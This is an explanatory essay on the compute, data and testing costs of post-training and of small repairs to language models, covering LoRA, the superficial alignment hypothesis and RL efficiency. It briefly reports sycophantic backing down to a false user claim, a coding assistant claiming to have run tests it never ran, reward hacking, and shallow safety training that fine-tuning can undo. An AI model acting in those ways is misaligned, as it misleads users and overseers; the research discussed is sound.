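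The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists the computing used for each stage of training in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of running one GPU, the type of chip most developers train on. Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The company priced post-training at \$10,000, assuming a rent of \$2 per GPU-hour.

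That figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and trial experiments. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained on data from other models. An internal version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 supplied data for mathematics, code and logic, and an older DeepSeek model wrote answers for creative writing and simple questions. A developer who had to build those models first would need far more than 5,000 GPU-hours.

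In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report elapsed time instead, because they think it represents the resources involved better. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pretraining and two shorter stages after it took about 47 days, and post-training took 9. The team ran SFT with four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and checks. The final RL runs lasted about five days, and the team lost at least one day of training to technical problems.

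Each of the four SFT runs used about 9,200 GPU-hours, roughly a thousand times as many as the hypothetical SFT repair, although the Olmo model has less than half as many parameters as the model in that repair.

Ciarfaglia and colleagues report that post-training EngGPT2, the Italian model, took about 4,000 of roughly 250,000 GPU-hours, and $3.6\times10^{20}$ of $5.7\times10^{22}$ FLOP.

| Model | Measure | Before post-training | Post-training | Post-training share of total |
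|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Petaflop/s-days | 3,640 | 64.9 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | GPU-hours | 2,783,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | Days | 47 | 9 | 16% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | GPU-hours | 249,000 | 4,000 | 1.6% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | FLOP | $5.6\times10^{22}$ | $3.6\times10^{20}$ | 0.6% |

The two rows for EngGPT2 describe the same training, but post-training's share is two and a half times as large in GPU-hours as in FLOP because post-training used the chips less efficiently. The chips ran at about 21% of their peak speed on average in pretraining and well below 10% in post-training. Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute the lower speed to generating answers token by token, frequent pauses to synchronise the chips, evaluation steps and small batches of data. GPU-hours are the better guide to what the developer pays because they include the time when chips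 do little arithmetic, which a FLOP count leaves out.

Measuring in days can exaggerate post-training's share further, because a developer may use fewer chips for it and leave some idle between runs. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days to make an improved version. Including those days would raise post-training's share of the days from 16% to 39%. But the extra run used only 224 GPUs, so it took about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 11% of the approximately one million used in the earlier stages.

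The table does not include any of the largest recent RL runs, which have increased the amount of computing used for post-training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the RL stage of the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 used 512 GPUs for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours. That is almost 30,000 times as much as the hypothetical SFT repair would take. The number of GPUs also varies widely. RL for the model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) ran on 24 GPUs, 8 for training and 16 for generating answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a capacity of up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generating answers.

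If each of the five major GPT-4o updates in a year took as large a share of pretraining compute as EngGPT2's post-training did, measured in GPU-hours, together they would add about 8% to the pretraining total. At DeepSeek-V3's share, they would add about 1%. A year of weekly SFT repairs like the hypothetical one would add about 0.01%. These figures cover only training, not making data or testing the results. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating synthetic data for the Olmo 3 models took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different type of chip.

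### What LoRA saves

LoRA, which A3 used for its repairs, makes a training run cheaper still, though it saves much more memory than arithmetic. A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, called matrices. To each original matrix $W$, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

The scaling factor $\gamma$ is fixed, and only $B$ and $A$ change during the repair. Their shared narrow dimension is called the rank, and a higher rank lets them store more of what the model learns.

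For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights. At rank 8, $B$ has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Together they hold 16,000 numbers, so the repair trains 1.6% as many numbers as full fine-tuning, which changes every weight.

The saving in arithmetic is smaller. For each token, full fine-tuning needs three rounds of a million multiply-and-add steps: one to compute the matrix's output, one to carry the error back to its inputs, and one to work out the changes to the weights. LoRA needs the first two rounds because the text and the error must pass through the original matrix, but it replaces the third with about 48,000 steps for $B$ and $A$. This reduces the total from 3 million steps to about 2.05 million, or 68% of the original. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) sets out this calculation and gives LoRA's general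 requirement as slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

In the hypothetical SFT repair, LoRA would cut the chip time from about 9 hours to about 6, a saving that hardly matters. The relative saving is even smaller in RL, because generating the answers and running the reference model take as much computing as before. The total falls only from about $10N$ to $8N$ per token.

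Memory is a bigger obstacle for many developers. For each weight it trains, training software typically also stores a gradient (the direction in which to change the weight) and two running averages of past gradients. It often keeps these at higher precision than the weights need when the model is only answering questions. At 2 bytes per weight, the hypothetical model takes 140 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning adds 840 gigabytes of gradients and averages, at 4 bytes each. If LoRA trains 1.6% as many numbers, the new matrices and everything stored for them add only about 16 gigabytes. Both totals leave out the intermediate results of each pass, which also need memory.

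A common machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips would therefore have enough memory for the LoRA repair but not the full one. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. One server can also keep many sets of LoRA matrices in memory, which makes it easier to compare several versions of a repair.

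### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

These savings are useful only if LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and trying a range of learning rates for each. On two SFT datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, high-rank LoRA lowered the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank LoRA did too at first, but it fell behind once the added matrices reached their capacity.

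LoRA also had to be applied to the right layers. Many earlier users had applied it only to the attention layers, but this worked clearly worse than applying it to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. The attention-only version did worse even when it trained slightly more parameters (250 million against 240 million). LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, so a developer who switched methods and kept the old settings could easily conclude that LoRA does not work.

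LoRA lost more performance than full fine-tuning when batches were large, meaning that many examples were processed before each change to the weights. Raising LoRA's rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this is a limited drawback for a small repair.

In RL, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because an RL reward carries very little information. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 math problems. If each reward supplies one bit, such as right or wrong, the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn. The rank-1 matrices for that model had 3 million parameters.

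SFT data contain more information, but LoRA still has more than enough capacity for a small repair. Thinking Machines Lab puts the typical upper limit on that information at about one bit per token. The 10,000 conversations in the hypothetical repair contain 10 million tokens, counting each conversation once, so they hold at most about 10 million bits. At 1.6% of the model's parameters, LoRA would train more than a billion.

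LoRA may not match full fine-tuning in a large post-training run. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of plain text in another. Thinking Machines Lab cites this paper as evidence that LoRA falls behind when the training resembles pretraining, but believes that LoRA keeps up in most post-training.

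Its evidence applies less directly to a repair like the February one. The SFT experiments measured loss, not whether a particular fault had disappeared in conversation, and the RL experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Training so few parameters also does not guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact, as the damage to A3's Llama model showed.

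## Why can so little training change what a model does?

The February repair uses about 1/500,000 of the computing that went into pretraining, which is far too little to teach a model much about calendars or conversation. The usual explanation is that pretraining has already produced the ability, and fine-tuning changes when the model uses it. The assistant in the example answered 29 before the user objected, so it could already produce the right answer. Its pretraining data also included many exchanges in which people politely stand by a fact and many in which they back down. It can write either kind, and the repair makes it more likely to stand by the fact.

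If this is right, a handful of examples should often be enough to change what a model does, and the old behaviour should still be in the model afterwards. The evidence is good for the first prediction and more limited for the second.

### Eighty examples, then a thousand

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early demonstration at OpenAI. The researchers set out to change how GPT-3 answered questions on eight sensitive subjects, including health, terrorism and human beauty. They wrote down a position on each, such as that beauty is subjective, and fine-tuned the model on 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions were on broad topics such as history and technology, and only ten dealt with subjects on which the model had done badly.

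OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) reports a fine-tuning dataset of about 120 kilobytes, roughly one part in 4.75 million of the 570 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-3. The percentage given in the post is a hundred times too small.

Any well-written text might have improved the answers, so Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia. Human raters, who did not know which model wrote each answer, scored 120 answers from each model for how well they matched the intended positions. The models trained on the 80 examples scored higher than both the control models and the originals, and their ratings rose with model size. On an automatic measure of toxicity, the control models scored between the originals and the models trained on the 80 examples. Most scores on 18 tests of ability stayed within 1%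 of the original model's, and all stayed within 3%.

Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close match in the training data, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that it drew on similar text from pretraining. That would also explain why larger models, which learn more from pretraining, responded better. But GPT-3 was a base model, with no earlier post-training to undo. An assistant that has already learned to give in may need more training.

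Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a whole assistant in much the same way. In *LIMA*, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, using only SFT. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They trained the model 15 times over the full set, about 750,000 tokens. By the formula $C\approx6ND$, this took $4.4\times10^{18}$ FLOP, about a third of the computing in the hypothetical February repair.

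People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues named their explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which format to use with users. The model trained on their 1,000 examples could hold a fairly coherent conversation, though none of the examples were dialogues. When they retrained the base model with 30 dialogues added, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. These results support the hypothesis because 30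 dialogues are too few to teach conversation from nothing.

LIMA's success was limited. People still preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. With 13 safety examples in its training data, the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts. Repairing a model is harder than getting it to produce answers that people often like, because a repair has to remove a fault reliably.

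### How small a change is enough

A small dataset could still cause a complicated change in the weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how simple the change can be. Instead of training all the weights, they trained a short list of $d$ numbers, $z$, and used a fixed random rule $P$ to spread these over the whole model:

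$$\theta=\theta_0+P(z)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights and $\theta$ the fine-tuned ones. The researchers looked for the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning gave 85% accuracy, the target was 76.5%.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, learned to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing when researchers trained only 207 numbers and used a random rule to turn them into changes to the weights. Doing the same for pairs of questions took 774 numbers. Because the rule was random, the researchers had not picked out especially useful weights. Many adequate solutions must therefore lie near the pretrained weights, and LoRA also exploits this property.

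Pretraining seems to create this property. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps. As pretraining went on, the model needed fewer numbers for six language tasks, although pretraining never trained it on those tasks. Across existing models, larger ones also tended to need fewer. These were classification tasks, though, and choosing between two labels is much simpler than answering a user. The 90% threshold also leaves out the last part of the improvement, which may be the hardest to get.

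A newer measure covers models that write text. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how long a computer program has to be to get a certain score out of a model:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's weights, which don't count towards its length. The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a set of added weights, so the same measure applies to all three ways of adapting a model. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, but the length of any program that reaches the target score is an upper limit.

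With no added program beyond a minimal prompt, three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. A 545-byte program is too short to contain the mathematics, so the mathematics must have come from the model. In a separate comparison using a smaller Olmo model, the best result was 67.6% with pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones.

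### What remains after fine-tuning

None of this shows whether fine-tuning deletes the old behaviour or leaves it in place and adds something that usually stops the model from using it. It is hard to tell which happens in a large assistant, because nobody has a full list of its abilities. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore used small models whose abilities they had chosen.

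Jain and colleagues trained one model mainly to count how often the letter "a" appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". The fine-tuning strings always had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could keep counting "a" and add one. When pretraining had included very little counting of "b", the model took this shortcut, and it failed on strings without the pattern. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

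Several tests showed that the original ability was still present underneath. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons (the model's small internal units) restored much of the model's ability to count "a"s. A probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal values, could usually still recover the number of "a"s, though fine-tuning at a higher learning rate reduced what it could recover in some cases.

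The researchers also trained small story-writing models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. After being trained to stop, one model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the first model used twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. Testing only the stories written before retraining would not have shown that the first model could return to using twists much faster. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on only about 16 stories. The training losses, which are less noisy, support the same conclusion.

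In larger models, too, safety training can mainly change how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models of about 7 billion parameters with their base versions. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and calculated the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later.

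The first few words of a reply strongly affect whether it is harmful. The safety-trained Llama 2 model began about 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%. The base model could already write refusals but rarely began one on its own.

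Ordinary training teaches a model little beyond how to open its answer. People who write example refusals do not normally start them with half a harmful answer. In RL, a model that has learned to refuse at once hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice in recovering from one. Qi and colleagues showed that training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals can extend the effect beyond the opening.

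Safety training is often shallow, but this is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training in stages strengthens its effect later in a response. Across three models, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text averaged 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

A repair of the February fault could be shallow too. The model might mainly learn not to start its reply with "You're right", and still agree to 28 days if its reply began with an apology for some other reason. The refusal studies did not test this, but a developer could by checking what the model writes after such an opening.

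### Evidence that more training adds more

The superficial alignment hypothesis fits the evidence less well when the goal is high performance on hard tasks. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call it "at best, an over-simplification" in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned models from three families on increasing numbers of examples. Scores in mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions kept rising in line with a power law, in which each doubling of the data multiplies performance by about the same factor.

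LIMA had found the opposite in a smaller model, whose scores levelled off even with up to 16 times as much training data. But LIMA used ChatGPT to grade how helpful the answers were, while Raghavendra and colleagues used tests with objective scoring. A model can probably learn the style of a good answer from a few examples and still need many more to answer difficult questions correctly.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis needs a target score. A short program can bring a model to a good score even if the best score needs a much longer one. This makes the two sets of results compatible but weakens the hypothesis. Their results also show that full post-training does more than make existing abilities easier to reach. The best mathematics score they could reach with a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training, although the post-training data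 included training examples for that test.

The dispute is sharper over RL, which developers routinely use to improve mathematical reasoning by rewarding answers that a program can check. One side thinks RL only makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) reviews evidence for this view. Gandhi and colleagues found that base models already backtrack and check their work, and Venhoff and colleagues found that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. Wang and colleagues recovered much of the gain from RL just by starting a base model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3.

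In theory, too, a model that never produces a correct solution has nothing to learn from in RL, because RL rewards only answers the model produces. The formula for the best solution under the RL objective likewise multiplies each answer's starting probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining did not provide.

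*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues instead that RL improves simple steps the model can already do some of the time, and the model then combines them into solutions it could not reach before. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 35% of the time.

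Researchers often test the two views with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If RL only selects among existing solutions, the base model should match the RL-trained model given enough attempts. In the ten-step example, a hundred attempts would give the base model only about a 9% chance of success. Studies with synthetic tasks, such as combining given numbers to reach a target, have found that RL substantially improves pass@k, which suggests that RL can add new solutions.

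The disagreement is partly about words. The base model in the example could solve the problem in principle but almost never would in practice, so either side could cite the result as support. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", describes a middle position, in which the change is small but the base model does not make it by itself.

### What this means for a repair

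Most repairs of false agreement do not depend on how this dispute ends. A model that correctly says February 2024 had 29 days, then changes its answer when the user objects, can already produce the right answer and defend it, so training only has to select that behavior. But if the model has not learned which years are leap years, a few corrected conversations may teach it only to repeat 29 for 2024, and teaching it the rule may take much more data. The claim that repairs need little training is therefore safer for habits than for missing skills or knowledge.

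A repair that takes little training may not last if it leaves the old behaviour in the model. Later fine-tuning can undo safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Each new round of repair can therefore undo any of the earlier ones, and a fault that the developer fixed in spring could come back with an unrelated update in autumn. Narrow training also sometimes has broad effects, so a small repair can change behaviour that the developer did not intend to change.

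We don't know how often old faults survive in this way. The most direct evidence, from Jain and colleagues, comes from tiny models with artificial tasks, and the work on first tokens covers only refusals in models that are old and small by current standards. Both suggest that old faults are likely to survive a light repair at a low learning rate. They do not show that every repair is a wrapper, and the results on deeper safety training suggest that the choice of data and method matters.

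Removing the February fault completely would be undesirable, since the assistant still has to back down when a user is right. A wrapper that responded to evidence and ignored mere insistence would be a good repair if it lasted. But a test that repeated the wording of the objections used in training could not distinguish it from a wrapper that responded only to that wording.

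## What does a repair cost besides the training run?

At the \$2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the 9 chip-hours of the hypothetical February repair would cost \$18. Preparing the data, running trials and testing the result would cost far more. This work also takes time, and people keep using the faulty version until it is done.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, divides such costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He uses "alignment tax" to mean any extra cost of getting an AI system to behave as intended. The first kind is lost performance, when the training makes the model worse at something else. The second is development effort, which covers staff time, computing and payments for human feedback. The third is delay, the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into an assistant fit for release. The developer bears the effort and delay before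 release, while users notice lost performance afterwards.

Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Its training took only 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. The percentages have different bases, but they suggest that people and data made up most of the cost. Leike adds that most of the development cost doesn't depend on model size. A clinician charges the same to review an answer from a small model as from a large one, so human work is a bigger share of the cost when the model is small.

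### What the data cost

Meta used 1.4 million human comparisons of answers to post-train Llama 2, released in 2023, according to *The state of post-training in 2025*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, on Interconnects. He estimates that post-training cost roughly \$10 million to \$20 million in all. For Llama 3.1, a year later, he puts it at more than \$50 million, with about 200 people working on post-training. These are an outsider's guesses, based mainly on staff numbers and data costs.

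Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about \$5 to \$20. At those prices, Llama 2's comparisons would have cost \$7 million to \$28 million. The high figure exceeds his estimate for all of post-training, so Meta probably paid closer to \$5 per comparison. For the February repair, 10,000 comparisons would cost \$50,000 to \$200,000, thousands of times the cost of the chips.

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, estimates that the total revenue of data-labelling companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs of leading models. This probably overstates the role of human data, because the revenue includes data that developers bought for experiments and unreleased models, while the computing figure excludes the computing used for them.

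Zhu and Kang's case studies each look at a single model. Training SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, took \$360 of computing and 600 annotations, which they value at about \$60,000. That training run is closer in size to a repair than most published examples. For MiniMax-M1, they compare \$500,000 of computing with \$14 million for 140,000 training samples. Both data figures assume \$100 per example, and MiniMax may have obtained many of its samples for less, for instance from another model. Even at \$10 per example, the data would have cost more than the computing in both cases.

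RL can need more elaborate material. The developer must supply tasks, each with a prompt and a way to grade the result, and sometimes a simulated website or program for the model to work in. Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build RL environments. Several said a task costs \$200 to \$2,000, and contracts often came to six or seven figures a quarter. A copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost about \$300,000. Simpler copies of websites cost around \$20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis, which notes that developers buy them once and reuse them for later models.

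Repairing the February fault requires none of this, because a short program can check for "29". But if a coding assistant claims to have run tests that it never ran, the developer needs working software projects and a grader that can detect whether the tests ran in order to repair the fault with RL. The people Barber and Denain spoke to worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. The developer has to revise the grader many times to prevent this, and a poorly designed grader could train a new fault into the model.

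### How far models have replaced human writers

Models now do much of the work that people did for Llama 2. Lambert estimates that a comparison by a model costs less than one cent, so 10,000 of them would cost under \$100. He says in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that published recipes no longer use many human-written examples for SFT. He thinks developers probably still use some human comparisons, but that model-written data plays a much bigger part. Anthropic's repair for relationship guidance fits this description.

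Generating the data for a small repair takes little computing. Writing 10,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each would need about a ninth of the arithmetic of the hypothetical SFT run.

People still have to define the right behaviour and check that the model-written examples follow it. If the grading model has the fault being repaired, it may approve replies that a person would reject. A full post-training run can also be expensive even when the data are cheap. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3, an open post-training project that bought no human data, cost more than \$1 million.

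### Most training runs are trials

A developer pays for many training runs whose models are never released to users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three companies spent on the pretraining and post-training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
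|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | \$5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | \$216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | \$141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies did not release. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP each model needed, using assumed chip prices and efficiency.

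The margins of error are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from \$5 million to \$51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share would be about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes research on them. These are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

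These figures suggest that human data is a less dominant cost than Zhu and Kang's ratio implies. If final runs made up a tenth of R&D computing costs across the industry, as at OpenAI, data costing 3.1 times as much as the final runs would cost about 30% as much as all R&D computing. Barber and Denain reach a similar view from newer figures. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over \$1 billion in a year on RL environments, while projections put OpenAI's R&D computing for 2026 at around \$19 billion.

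No one has published a comparable breakdown for small repairs. If each of the 30 trials in A3's search for settings had been as long as the run the researchers kept, that run would have used about 3% of the training compute. A developer can reuse good settings in the next round on the same model, so later repairs should take less compute. A new model may need a new search, as A3's Llama model did.

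### Testing and delay

A small repair needs nearly as much testing as a large one, because even a short run can change behaviour the developer did not mean to change. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model tests it on 100,000 prompts and it generates 1,000 tokens in reply to each. Generating the replies takes $1.4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, slightly more than the SFT repair. On the same chips, it would take several times as long as the repair, since models generate text slowly. Grading the replies costs extra, and so does testing each of several candidate checkpoints.

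The developer can then release the new checkpoint to a small share of users before giving it to everyone. This limits the harm if the tests missed something, but finding a rare regression takes many conversations. If a regression affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 100,000 conversations will contain only about ten cases, and someone has to notice them. A trial with fewer users has to run longer to collect as many conversations.

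Leike notes that the steps of full post-training happen in sequence, and each may need debugging and repetition. The process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but the company could later produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code. Leike warns that more capable models may need new methods, because people will struggle to judge their work on hard tasks. In that case, speeding up the old process would not help much.

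Users of a deployed assistant are left with the fault until the company releases a repair, whereas delaying the launch of a new assistant loses the company sales. The company therefore has a reason to test the repair quickly, even though hurried testing makes it more likely that the repair adds another fault.

### The European one-third rule

EU law adds little to the cost of a small repair. The AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. Under guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, the duties cover only the modification, so the new provider documents its changes and the data it added. The guidelines are not legally binding,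 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The hypothetical model took $6.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to pretrain, so the threshold would be about $2.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP. The February repair uses about 1/167,000 of that. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The repair is far below both.

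The rule does not apply to a developer that repairs its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must still keep its documentation up to date. If the model is classed as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the developer must also evaluate it, including with adversarial testing.

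Compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI needed only 80 examples to change GPT-3's answers on sensitive subjects. A company could make another developer's assistant much more sycophantic with far less compute than the threshold.

### Post-training has grown since 2024

Developers now use a much larger share of their compute for post-training, mainly for RL. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 0.2% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of its pretraining compute. If pretraining had taken as many GPU-hours as V3's, post-training would have taken over 266,000, compared with 5,000 for V3.

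DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and searching for information. The specialists wrote training data for the final model, which then went through a last stage of RL. This stage trained the model on reasoning, tool use and human preferences together, which DeepSeek says helps to avoid catastrophic forgetting. The company also generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for tool-use tasks.

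Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a still larger share. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says it used 20 times as much RL as for the previous version of its coding model, on the same pretrained base. Post-training took more compute than pretraining the base. For the later Composer 2.5, which started from an openly available model, Cursor says 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% was the base model's pretraining, Cursor's own training used more than five times as much compute as that pretraining, well above the EU's one-third threshold.

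Both companies used this computing mainly to add new skills. Correcting a habit does not necessarily take more computing than before, because a developer can still train a finished checkpoint briefly on 10,000 conversations. But a developer that repairs a model by rerunning post-training now has much more to rerun. Using specialists might reduce the work if the developer can keep most of them and repeat only the stages that combine them.

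### How much the model learns from RL

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL uses this computing inefficiently. He compares how much information a model can learn from each token. In pretraining, the model learns from every token whether its prediction was right. Ord estimates that a token supplies at most 16 bits of information early on, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well.

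In RL with a pass-or-fail grade, a whole answer supplies at most one bit of information. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token answer, and a millionth of a bit per token for a task that takes a million tokens. Ord estimates the overall loss of information per unit of computing at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that grades for partial success could supply more information. The information can also differ in value, since whether an answer succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a careless internet comment rarely matters. His best guess is that RL teaches narrow skills well but generalizes to other subjects less than pretraining does.

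Inefficiency matters less for the February repair because the model has so little to learn. The hypothetical RL repair produces 400,000 graded answers, which supply at most 400,000 bits. An answer supplies a full bit only if the model is equally likely to pass or fail. If the model keeps the correct answer 20% of the time, each attempt supplies about 0.7 bits on average, and at 99% only about 0.08. RL is therefore least informative when the developer is trying to remove the last few failures. It would also be expensive for a fault that appears only at the end of long tasks.

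In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses published results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that RL training must grow 10,000-fold to bring the same gain as letting the model use 100 times as much computing when it answers. He concludes that further large increases in RL will soon become impractical.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for Ord's estimate is thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. His estimate may also not hold for current methods, because in a separate study with much less computing, a newer RL method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of using a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. Low information per token can't explain the poor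 returns by itself. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, every gain would need 10,000 times as much computing, but each further tenfold increase would still bring as much improvement as before.

### A small repair and a full rerun

The hypothetical model took 4.4 million chip-hours to pretrain. The table compares the SFT repair with full post-training at two fractions of that compute, assuming a price of \$2 per chip-hour.

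| | SFT repair | Post-training at 1% | Post-training at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 9 | 44,000 | 440,000 |
| Cost of renting chips | \$18 | \$88,000 | \$880,000 |
| Compared with the SFT repair | 1 | about 4,900 times | about 49,000 times |

None of the three columns includes the cost of trials, data or testing. These costs make up nearly all of the bill for the small repair, so cheaper chips would hardly reduce it. In a full rerun, the chips are also a major cost, and each trial of the complete process adds that cost again.

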